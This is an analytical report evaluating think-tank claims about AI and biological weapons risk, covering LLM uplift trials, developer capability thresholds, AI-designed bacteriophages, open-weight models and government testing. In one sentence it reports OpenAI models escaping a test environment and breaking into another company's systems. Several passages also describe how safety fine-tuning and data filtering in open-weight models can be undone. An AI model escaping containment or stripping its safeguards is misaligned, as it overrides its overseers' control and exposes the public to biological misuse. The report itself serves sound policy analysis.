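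The report's evidence about the Chinese developer DeepSeek is weaker. Amodei said in a February 2025 interview that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing dangerous biological information, some of it hard to find on Google or in textbooks. His company competes with DeepSeek, and CSIS cites no published results for the comparison. Even a model that answers every question may not give answers that would help an attacker. But if DeepSeek's model had no blocks and its answers were useful, the safeguards at American companies would protect against less than they appear to, because an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead.

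### What design tools could add

Adamson and Allen link the risk of deadlier attacks to biological design tools (BDTs). *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) makes a similar distinction, treating LLMs mainly as a way for more people to gain existing capabilities and considering design tools separately.

CSIS's main example is Evo 2, which was the largest AI foundation model in biology at its release. Its developers trained it on 30 times as much data as the first Evo, released a year earlier, and it could process more than eight times as much genetic information at once. CSIS reports that it can design the genomes of entirely new organisms. Evo 2 performs poorly on many harmful viruses because its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but users may be able to undo this safeguard.

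Adamson and Allen's concern about Evo 2 is therefore about its successors. They reason that if such tools can generate useful sequences, more capable ones could presumably generate harmful ones. They give the hypothetical example of a malicious actor using a future tool to design a flu virus that is both highly lethal and highly contagious. Evo 2's reported results don't show how close anyone is to doing that, and predicting the effects of mutations in one human gene is a much narrower task than designing such a virus.

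CSIS uses estimates from Epoch AI to show how fast the field is moving. From 2017 to 2021, the computing power used to train the leading tools grew nearly 21 times per year, doubling in just under three months. Training data grew nearly 10 times per year. Growth in both has since slowed to two or three times per year, so they now double roughly every 8 to 12 months. CSIS reports the slowdown but emphasizes it less than the earlier boom. Even at 2.5 times per year, computing power would grow about 100 times in five years. An individual tool can also advance much faster than the average, as Evo did with its thirtyfold increase in data.

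But these measure what goes into a model. Doubling the computing power does not double a tool's ability to design a working virus, particularly if the relevant data do not exist. Peppin and colleagues expect AI to progress more slowly and less predictably in biology than in other fields, because biological data are expensive to produce and many of the datasets are proprietary.

The National Academies' March 2025 report reached a similar conclusion about the data. According to the Academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the committee found that existing tools could already design and redesign toxins, though the resulting threat would probably be local. The tools might be able to model some features linked to an existing pathogen's virulence, but poor data and the complexity of biology limited them. No tool could design a new virus, and the committee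 knew of no dataset that could be used to train such a tool.

Adamson and Allen accept the last of these findings and say that BDTs cannot yet design pandemic pathogens. They give toxins less weight in their estimate of the threat and discuss them mainly in relation to DNA screening, citing a study in which some screening software missed toxins redesigned with AI. That emphasis is odd in a report on terrorism, because a local toxin attack is closer to what terrorists have attempted than an engineered pandemic is, and it is the only form of design misuse that the Academies considered already possible.

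They argue that the shortage of data will not last. Companies are building datasets to train tools that can design new organisms, and the Trump administration has asked agencies to explore a large genome-sequencing program. An unnamed biosecurity expert told CSIS that capabilities would probably improve substantially in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. In August 2024, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Fordham, some of whom worked on Evo 2, argued in a paper that the ingredients for highly concerning models "may already exist or soon will". These are informed judgments about the direction of progress, but they do not show that more data of the kind now being collected would be enough to design a pathogen.

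### The dispute over current models

Peppin and 12 coauthors published the main opposing view in December 2024. They asked whether the theories of how AI increases biological risk were sound and whether researchers had tested them well. They found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that the available studies did not support the idea that current LLMs significantly increased the risk.

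For LLMs, they relied on three studies that CNAS had also used, by Soice and colleagues, RAND and OpenAI, and on Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail to judge the finding. Peppin and colleagues add that few people could act on such information, citing estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

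One of Adamson and Allen's two replies is that "no serious approach to national security" can focus only on risks identical to those that have already occurred, as Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks showed. This answers a claim that Peppin and colleagues did not quite make. They note that nobody is known to have caused harm with a biological AI tool, but most of their argument concerns experiments. They call biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and say it would be irresponsible to dismiss it. Past surprise attacks also don't show which new danger to prepare for, since the same reasoning would apply to any imaginable attack.

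The argument is stronger as a case for low-cost precautions. A government can reasonably adopt an inexpensive measure that also helps against threats unrelated to AI before anyone proves that the danger has arrived. Adamson and Allen describe their proposals as "high-return, low-cost" and say they should not slow industry. A costly restriction on research would need stronger evidence than the report provides.

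They also reply that the review was already out of date, and they are largely right. It relied on tests of models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, so it could not settle what newer models could do. By August 2025, OpenAI expected to cross its High threshold soon, Anthropic could no longer rule out crossing its own, and o3 had outscored most of the virologists who took the test.

However, Adamson and Allen go too far when they say that both companies had come to flag "substantial and immediate" risks. The April statement they cite from OpenAI was about the near future and accompanied models that OpenAI rated below High. They also write that LLMs were "approaching or even exceeding" critical thresholds. There is good evidence for "approaching", but none of the developers' assessments they cite found that a model had definitely crossed a threshold for helping novices.

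Relying on developers is partly unavoidable. They can test models without safeguards, and Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results as sensitive. But the companies choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide what to publish. A company may gain from appearing powerful or responsible, or from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. CSIS attributes this suspicion to Vice President J.D. Vance and rejects it in the case of biological weapons. Decisions that burden a company, such as tightening the safeguards on its own product, are therefore better evidence than its warnings, though they too show concern rather than a measured effect.

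The review has the same problem, since four of its authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers that could benefit if governments worried less. The two sides also depend on some of the same expertise. Peppin and colleagues note that three of their four studies involved one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte bought in April 2024. Gryphon helped design questions for OpenAI's Deep Research assessment, and Deloitte graded Anthropic's trials. The later findings are therefore less independent of the earlier ones than they might seem from the number of separate reports.

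Neither side had a study of whether an LLM's advice helps a novice succeed in the laboratory. Peppin and colleagues knew of no research linking access to information through LLMs with the later steps of an attack, and Adamson and Allen, writing eight months later, cite none.

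## How the two estimates compare with test results

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the missing study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. It reports a randomized trial in which novices did real laboratory work, about half of them with help from LLMs. The trial ended in August 2025, the month CSIS published its report. It bears directly on CNAS's indicator for experimental instructions and on CSIS's fear that LLMs will lower the barriers for people with little training.

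### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

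Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff gave them objectives but no protocols or technical advice, and the participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) formed a core series that models how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

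Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). These results show no benefit from LLMs, but two more successes in the LLM group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with LLMs and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

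The LLM group did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and significant. The LLM group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

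Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that an LLM makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They ran this analysis because the planned comparison was uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a clear result from that comparison would.

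The trial neither confirms nor refutes the two institutes' warnings. It is fairly good evidence that the LLMs of mid-2025 did not turn average novices into competent virus makers. The upper estimate for the core sequence was a 2.35-fold improvement, which would raise a 6.6 percent success rate to about 15 percent. Anthropic had earlier suggested that a larger improvement, 2.8-fold, would be acceptable. But CNAS had written only that LLMs "may soon" help attackers obtain biological agents, and CSIS that they were "on the cusp" of helping novices. Both statements would fit the results if LLMs helped moderately in 2025 and later models helped much more.

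The largest gap in the evidence concerns later models. The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier, but they worked alone and had only eight weeks. A terrorist group could pool its members' skills and keep trying.

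The internet group's results should also worry sceptics. More than half of these novices learned to grow cells without an LLM or a teacher, although scientists traditionally learn this skill from a mentor. Five of them finished the whole core sequence.

### The gap between computer and laboratory tasks

Results on computer-based biology problems are very different. The main result of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* was that LLMs made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

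*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review published in September, warns against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. Still, better models can't explain the gap, because both studies used models of the same generation.

This may be partly because novices are poor at using LLMs. In the computer-based study, LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to them. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, and the people who used LLMs most did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. If so, tests of models alone overstate the immediate danger. But the gap between LLMs alone and novices using them could narrow without any advance in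 biology, as interfaces improve and people get used to working with LLMs.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some researchers think the laboratory barrier was never as high as sceptics claim. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these they identify which elements of success in a technical project an LLM can put into words.

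Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live, disease-causing virus from commercially ordered DNA, and conclude that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested the quality of the instructions without testing whether users could follow them successfully. The bomb maker's success shows that a determined person can master dangerous chemistry, but it doesn't show how many others failed, and growing living material poses different problems.

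Chan and colleagues reach the opposing conclusion that AI mainly improves people's performance on digital tasks, while tacit knowledge and physical execution remain "substantial barriers". They rely heavily on the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose low statistical power weakens their conclusion. The participants' opinions give it some direct support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and the LLM group's confidence in its tools fell during the study. Hong and colleagues think that skills such as sterile technique, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Brent and McKelvey wrote before these results came out.

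The two sides partly mean different things by "tacit knowledge." OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the term for multiple-choice questions like those OpenAI had given Deep Research, whose answers are obscure but can be written down. OpenAI's two open-weight models scored above 63 percent, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, but below the experts' consensus score. Brent and McKelvey's claim is well supported if they mean this kind of unpublished know-how, but a written test can't show whether someone has the manual skill.

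The trial also suggests that a lack of manual skill was only part of what stopped the novices. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The LLM group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better models could correct the wrong information that models gave in 2025, which weakens the argument of sceptics who cite the trial as proof of a lasting physical barrier.

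### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's assessments have since moved beyond "on the cusp". Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons.

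In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated its new model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2. In September, it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

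These decisions support CSIS's warning about novices better than the companies' earlier forecasts did. They are also close to what Amodei predicted to the Senate in 2023. But Anthropic made both the prediction and the assessments, and treating a model as having a capability doesn't mean the company watched novices build anything. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives "limited" help to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons.

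The finding on novel weapons is less reassuring than it looks, partly because Anthropic reworded the threshold, CB-2, in what it calls a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company policies, reports that CB-2 had focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model could speed up an expert team considerably without replacing the best specialist in the field, so a model below CB-2 may still be dangerous if a state or a well-funded group uses it.

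Outsiders can check these judgments only in part. MCNAIR independently reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also stayed below CB-2, and noted how much the assessment depended on tests that people have to run. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May 2026. Tests with people are more realistic, but slow and hard for others to repeat.

### Laboratory automation

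CNAS also told officials to watch whether automated equipment reduces the need for experimental expertise. There has been clear technical progress in this area. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks for LLM agents, which use software tools to complete work in several steps. Every agent tested outperformed the median human expert, including on laboratory automation. In three follow-up experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

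Another system, BioMARS, combines LLM agents with a two-armed robot. It generates a protocol, turns it into instructions for the robot and checks for errors as it works. BioMARS grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In the trial, nearly 45 percent of the novices who had only the internet to help them failed at their version of this task.

These results weaken the argument that the need for tacit knowledge will always protect against novices, since someone with access to a capable robot would need less of it, but they don't show that a novice could get that access. Scientists built the systems and demonstrated them under controlled conditions, and a robot that handles one routine well may be useless for the next step. CNAS's indicator concerns the expertise a user still needs, and nobody appears to have measured it by giving novices an automated laboratory or a cloud lab account.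 Hong and colleagues say their estimate does not apply to LLMs connected to such tools.

### Viruses designed with AI

CSIS reported in August 2025 that biological design tools could not design self-replicating pathogens. A month later, King, Driscoll and colleagues posted a preprint, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, that made part of this out of date. They used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. *Science* published the study in August 2026.

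King and colleagues used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design new viruses, with a small, well-studied bacteriophage as a template. CSIS had used the same models to illustrate how quickly the field was advancing. The new viruses infected the bacteria the researchers had chosen. Bacteriophages are considered harmless to people, but they replicate, so AI is no longer limited to designing simpler things such as individual proteins.

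Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* quotes Simon Jackson of Waikato University, who notes that only about 5 percent of the designs worked. Half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, which suggests that natural evolution helped finish the designs. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University thinks the biosafety risk is lower than with LLMs, because researchers have to test each design in the laboratory and most fail. This is a good reason to doubt that an amateur could use such a tool, but it would be less of an obstacle for a state laboratory that could test hundreds of designs.

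Chan and colleagues list the separate steps between predicting what a protein does and creating a dangerous organism. Making a viable virus is near the top of that list, but to threaten people, a virus would also need, for example, to replicate efficiently in human hosts, spread between them and evade immunity. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers designed a new human pathogen with AI and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* likewise says that the bacteriophage study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. Scientific American quotes one expert who urges great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life.

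How soon anyone could take that step depends largely on data. The unnamed expert who spoke to CSIS expected new datasets to solve the problem, but García Ojalvo expects data for these models to remain limited and doubts there will be a leap in efficiency. The bacteriophage result came sooner than the CSIS report suggested, but it used a type of virus that Evo's developers had not excluded from the training data. It is therefore weak evidence about how soon tools could design viruses that infect people.

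The study shows progress on one of CNAS's indicators, the precision engineering of viruses, though only in viruses that infect bacteria. CNAS's remaining indicator, genetic susceptibility to disease, has no comparable new evidence. None of the trials, company assessments or design studies above examined whether AI could help target a weapon at a particular genetic group. CNAS called that capability speculative in 2024, and these results give no reason to revise that description.

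### Which statements held

| Statement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024: AI's effect on biological risk is marginal | Fair for LLMs at the time, since overtaken for computer-based work | Novices with LLMs became about four times more accurate on biology problems, but the laboratory trial found no clear gain |
| CNAS, 2024: LLMs may soon help nonstate actors obtain biological agents | Supported but not demonstrated | Anthropic treats several 2026 models as having CB-1 capabilities |
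| CNAS, 2024: genetically targeted weapons are speculative | Unchanged | No new test |
| CSIS, 2025: LLMs could soon drastically lower informational barriers | Largely held | Large gains on computer-based tasks |
| CSIS, 2025: LLMs are on the cusp of helping novices create biological threats | Cannot yet be judged independently | No laboratory trial with 2026 models |
| CSIS, 2025: design tools cannot design self-replicating pathogens | Overtaken for viruses of bacteria, still true of human pathogens on published evidence | Sixteen working bacteriophages |
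| CSIS, 2025: future design tools could help create more harmful pathogens | Cannot yet be judged | The forecast CSIS quotes runs to 2028–2030 |

CSIS was right about the direction of change, and its narrow claim about information has held up better than its broad claim about bioterrorism. CNAS's caution about the practical hurdles has also held up, but "marginal" no longer describes the help LLMs can give a novice at a computer. Three of CNAS's four indicators have changed since August 2025, though its list sets no threshold for a response.

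## Proposals on access to AI models

Both institutes made their recommendations before either the laboratory trial or the bacteriophage study came out, and their proposals for the models themselves were modest. CNAS asked for regular tests, better technical safeguards and, possibly later, licenses for a few design tools. CSIS asked Congress to fund the government's testers and asked the testers to start testing design tools. Neither called for an immediate limit on which models people may build or publish.

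### Tests and safeguards for LLMs

CNAS recommends "regular, rigorous assessments" of what foundation models can do in biology, covering the full lifecycle of a weapon. Assessors would need separate tasks for planning, acquisition, production and delivery, and would have to combine the results across these stages. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever a developer connected an existing model to new software or laboratory tools, because the change could make earlier results useless.

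OpenAI's GPT-4 trial covered every stage, but only through written exercises, and the 2025 laboratory trial left out planning and delivery. Researchers cannot responsibly test the release of a real agent, so part of any full assessment will still rely on written exercises.

The summary of the CNAS report does not specify who should test models or what score should cause alarm. Fifteen months later, another CNAS report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), named CAISI as the tester and proposed making it the lead agency for AI risks across the federal government. It also proposed that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, for use if voluntary arrangements fail. Egan and colleagues expect those arrangements to fall short, because openness will cost companies more over time and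 companies have little commercial reason to manage risks to the whole country. The Belfer Center likewise describes the safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary. But Egan and colleagues propose only that officials draft the mandate, and they do not specify what would trigger it.

CNAS's 2024 report also calls for investment in technical safeguards. The most familiar are guardrails on cloud-hosted models, which run on the developer's servers and receive users' queries over the internet. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, notes that the developer of such a model can filter harmful queries, restrict answers, watch for misuse and cut off a user. Users can still trick a model into answering harmful queries, and CSIS reports that this was easier with DeepSeek's R1 than with its Western counterparts. Filters can also block legitimate queries, such as a vaccine researcher's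 question that resembles a terrorist's.

"Unlearning" means removing hazardous knowledge from a model after training. Most developers use a weaker method, training the model further to decline harmful requests. Withers notes that this has largely failed to remove the capability, and that anyone who has the weights can reverse it easily and cheaply. Successful unlearning would offer more protection once a model is downloaded, because the user would have to restore the knowledge instead of switching off a refusal. CNAS asks for investment in unlearning but does not ask developers to adopt it, which suggests that Drexel and Withers did not think it was ready.

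A developer can also keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. CNAS describes this as finding new approaches to "information hazards", true information that can cause harm if it spreads. CSIS compares the method to teaching chemistry from a textbook with the chapters on explosives torn out, and warns that a good enough student might work out what the missing chapters contained. Excluding data can also hinder medical research. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, points out that data linking a virus's genome to disease severity could help someone enhance a pathogen, but scientists need the same data to develop vaccines and treatments.

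### Licenses for design tools, if the danger appears

CNAS's most restrictive proposal is that, in the long term, the government should "consider" licensing a narrow set of biological design tools (BDTs) with potentially catastrophic capabilities, and only if such capabilities begin to appear. This caution fits CNAS's statement, when it announced the report, that the threat of AI-powered biological catastrophe is "largely speculative". A license is a heavy burden to put on scientists for a speculative danger. The proposal is also much narrower than the licensing that Allen called for in 2023 and later dropped.

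A licensing requirement would make it illegal to release or use certain tools without permission. The summary doesn't specify whether developers or users would need a license. Licensing developers would affect a few laboratories, while licensing users could affect thousands of scientists.

The condition for starting is also vague. CNAS's wording allows the argument that the capability began to appear in September 2025, when researchers reported working bacteriophages designed with AI, but also the objection that these viruses don't count because they don't infect people.

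Timing is a harder problem because once developers publish a tool's weights, the government can punish unlicensed use but can't take back the copies. It would therefore have to test design tools during development to detect dangerous capabilities before publication. CNAS's recommendation on testing mentions foundation models, a term that covers only some design tools. CSIS explicitly called for testing design tools a year later, and CNAS's licensing proposal depends on such tests.

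### Open weights

Open-weight models are the main obstacle to all of these safeguards, and the Evo series is the clearest example. According to CSIS, Evo 1's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data and published the weights, and within weeks other scientists had added back some data of that kind, from a harmless virus family. This is good evidence that users can undo the safeguard, but not that anyone has turned Evo into a dangerous tool.

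Evo 2's developers used much the same safeguard, filtering harmful data out of the training set, and acknowledged in their paper that further training might get around it. Adamson and Allen think this kind of workaround is fairly likely to happen again. They say that making a weapon with such a model would still take considerable expertise, but worry that experts could restore the harmful data and less skilled people could then use the retrained model. Rivera concludes that filtering data works only if the developer also controls the weights, and that it should not be a primary defense.

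Most developers of biological models do not appear to do even this much. CSIS cites an Epoch AI survey of 370 models that found safeguards in fewer than 3 percent. The survey counted evaluations, access controls and the filtering of training data as safeguards. It relied on developers' publications, so it would have missed any safeguard they didn't mention. Many of the models are small, single-task tools that may not need safeguards. The share of the most capable tools that have safeguards would be a more useful figure than the overall percentage.

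CSIS presents the weakness of these safeguards as one of two main gaps in US defenses, but none of its three recommendations would close it. Adamson and Allen do not ask developers to withhold weights or suggest an alternative to filtering data. The tests they recommend could show that a safeguard is easy to remove, but someone else would have to act on the results.

CNAS had addressed open weights more directly in Withers's April 2024 comment to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency. NTIA had requested public comments that February because Executive Order 14110 required the department to consult the public about models with widely available weights. Withers wrote about AI in general and took his main example of misuse from cyber operations, but most of his points also apply to biology.

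Withers accepted that open weights have benefits. Researchers can examine how a model works, companies can adapt it to their needs, and customers can run it on their own machines without handing their data to a provider. He was less persuaded by the comparison with open-source software, whose supporters argue that public code is safer because more people can find and fix its flaws. That argument concerns flaws that harm the user. Fixing them does little to stop a user who intends to harm others, and publishing the weights makes it easier for that user to remove the safeguards.

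Further training can also add capabilities to an open-weight model after its release, when the developer can no longer recall it. Withers therefore wanted the government to check regularly whether adversaries held private datasets that could make a leading open-weight model more dangerous. In biology, a state laboratory might hold such a dataset, and no test of the original model would reveal what the laboratory could do with a version trained on that data.

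He stopped short of recommending that the government restrict all powerful open-weight models. He suggested "a potentially attractive strategy" of encouraging the spread of American models that are about level with China's or slightly ahead, while discouraging the release of the most advanced ones. Foreign users would then come to depend on American technology without receiving the best of it.

This strategy works better for competition with China than for biosecurity. If a Chinese model with open weights is equally good at biology, an American release gives a terrorist little that he couldn't already get. But two models with similar general ability can differ greatly in biology, depending on their training data. Officials who used the strategy to prevent biological attacks would have to compare the models on biology specifically.

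The strategy also depends on an American lead. Withers thought the gap between the best closed and open models might widen, because training costs were heading past $1 billion and developers were becoming more secretive about their methods and data. Nine months later DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, and Rivera notes that it performed comparably to leading closed models such as OpenAI's o1. At that point, at least, the gap was too small to give governments extra time.

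Other responses to the consultation varied widely. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) opposed restrictions, arguing that they would not reduce the risk effectively and would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) urged officials to consider marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do without it. Researchers make the same comparison when they measure uplift.

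NTIA decided against immediate restrictions. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it recommended that the government develop the ability to monitor powerful open models for risks, and collect evidence through standards, audits and disclosures, which it might make compulsory. This is close to CNAS's position on design tools, since both would monitor first and restrict later if necessary. Both approaches share a weakness, because the evidence for restricting a model may emerge only after the model is public.

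### Money for CAISI

CSIS's first recommendation is to fund people who can do the monitoring. The Trump administration's proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 would have cut funding for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by $325 million. CSIS puts the cut at nearly 30 percent and reports that it would also eliminate nearly 500 full-time jobs. The administration attributed the cut to NIST's support for a "radical climate agenda", which is unrelated to AI or biology.

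The same administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the agency more work. It made NIST and CAISI the main government contacts for testing frontier models for biological and other national security risks, and asked them to help monitor foreign models. CAISI was already evaluating commercial models before release, helping to write voluntary security standards and coordinating tests with the Defense and Energy Departments. Adamson and Allen argue that the government cannot recruit AI researchers, who can earn far more in industry, while it is cutting staff and pay. They want lawmakers to at least reconsider the cut, and preferably to increase funding.

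Their case that the cut would harm biological testing is less certain than the total suggests. They did not know which NIST offices would lose money, and they thought CAISI would probably avoid the deepest cuts because the Action Plan depends on it. CAISI is also a very small part of NIST. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) puts its appropriations at roughly $10 million a year, about one thirtieth of the proposed cut. Congress could therefore reject the whole cut and leave CAISI no better off, and no one can infer from CAISI's $10 million what Congress decided about NIST as a whole.

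Earmarking money for CAISI would be a more direct remedy, and CNAS has since argued for it. In a 2026 commentary, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan compare CAISI with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about $88 million a year and priority access to more than $2 billion in national computing resources. They cite analyses by CNAS and two other think tanks that recommend between $59 million and $100 million a year for CAISI, about six to ten times its current funding. They were writing after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, so their argument concerns AI risks in general. CAISI would still have to decide how much of any increase to spend on biology.

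Scanlon and Egan also want government oversight to cover models that companies use internally before releasing them. CNAS would do this by extending the oversight framework under Executive Order 14409. In early 2026, internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. That leaves little time for a trial with people but enough for automated tests, and the developer could still change the model or delay its release.

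### Tests of design tools

CSIS's second recommendation is that CAISI start testing the most advanced design tools for "high-impact" capabilities, including the design of new pathogens and the modification of known ones to evade DNA screening. Its main partner would be the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that CAISI's predecessor chaired. The taskforce includes the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, which have the biological expertise that an AI testing center may lack. Partner institutes abroad could help test open-source tools, but some American tools might have to stay in the United States for security or intellectual property reasons.

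Adamson and Allen say the tests must cover tools from universities and nonprofits, as well as tools that companies release under noncommercial licenses. This matters more for design tools than for LLMs. A program limited to companies' products might have missed Evo 2, which came partly from a nonprofit and a university. CAISI had recently narrowed its focus to "commercial" systems, and in August 2025 it was unclear whether that word covered Evo 2. CSIS's list of CAISI's work at that time includes biological tests of commercial models but no tests of design tools.

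The proposal doesn't explain what would follow a bad result. Adamson and Allen write that only the most powerful tools "should require testing", but they don't say whether developers would have to cooperate or wait for the result before publishing. If the weights are already public, CAISI can run the test without permission, but the result comes too late to prevent the release. The result could still help DNA companies know what to look for. Testing before publication would be more useful, but it would require the developer's consent or a new law.

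CAISI could not test hundreds of tools, so CSIS proposes choosing which ones to test by the amount of computing power and data used to train them. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, used a similar method. It required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

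Training a language model, or a genome model built the same way, takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, the small unit of text or genetic code that the model processes. A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data would need 6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10²³, and its developer would have had to report it. If the developer had stopped after 1.6 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10²² and no report would have been required, although the two versions would probably perform similarly.

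Any numerical limit is arbitrary in that way, but Rivera uses two existing tools to show a more serious problem. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train and would have exceeded the limit by 38 percent. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than one four-hundredth of the limit. Rivera argues that designing a new protein could create more hazards than predicting the shape of an existing one, so the order would have covered only the less worrying tool. Neither tool has proved dangerous, and the comparison shows only that the more worrying tool can be the one that took less computing power to train.

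LLMs have generally improved as developers used more computing power, but biological tools follow this pattern less closely, so computing power is a less reliable guide to their capabilities. Rivera reports that a small model called GEMME ranked tenth of 72 on a set of tests of predicting how mutations affect proteins, ahead of some much larger models. A threshold based on computing power can also miss a model that becomes more dangerous after release, since further training costs much less than building a model from scratch.

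A fixed limit on computing power also covers more tools each year. If the computing power behind leading tools grows 2.5 times annually, which is within the range CSIS reports, a developer now at a tenth of the limit will cross it in about two and a half years. CAISI would then have to test more tools or raise the limit, and officials could not determine from the calculation which choice was safe.

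CSIS proposes using computing power only as one way of choosing which tools to examine. This is reasonable because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and nobody can calculate danger. But the data requirement does not correct the main flaw, because the size of a dataset measures danger no better than computing power does. CAISI would need a way to add a small tool like RFdiffusion to the list when experts are worried about it.

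Rivera would replace the numerical limits with a list of dangerous capabilities, such as reliably generating the genomes of viruses that can replicate. Such a list is closer to what officials care about, but someone has to write it and devise the tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) complained in April 2025 that the government had issued no guidance on which biological risks were most important to evaluate. CSIS's proposal includes two capabilities but doesn't define how well a tool must perform before either becomes a concern.

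### Objections

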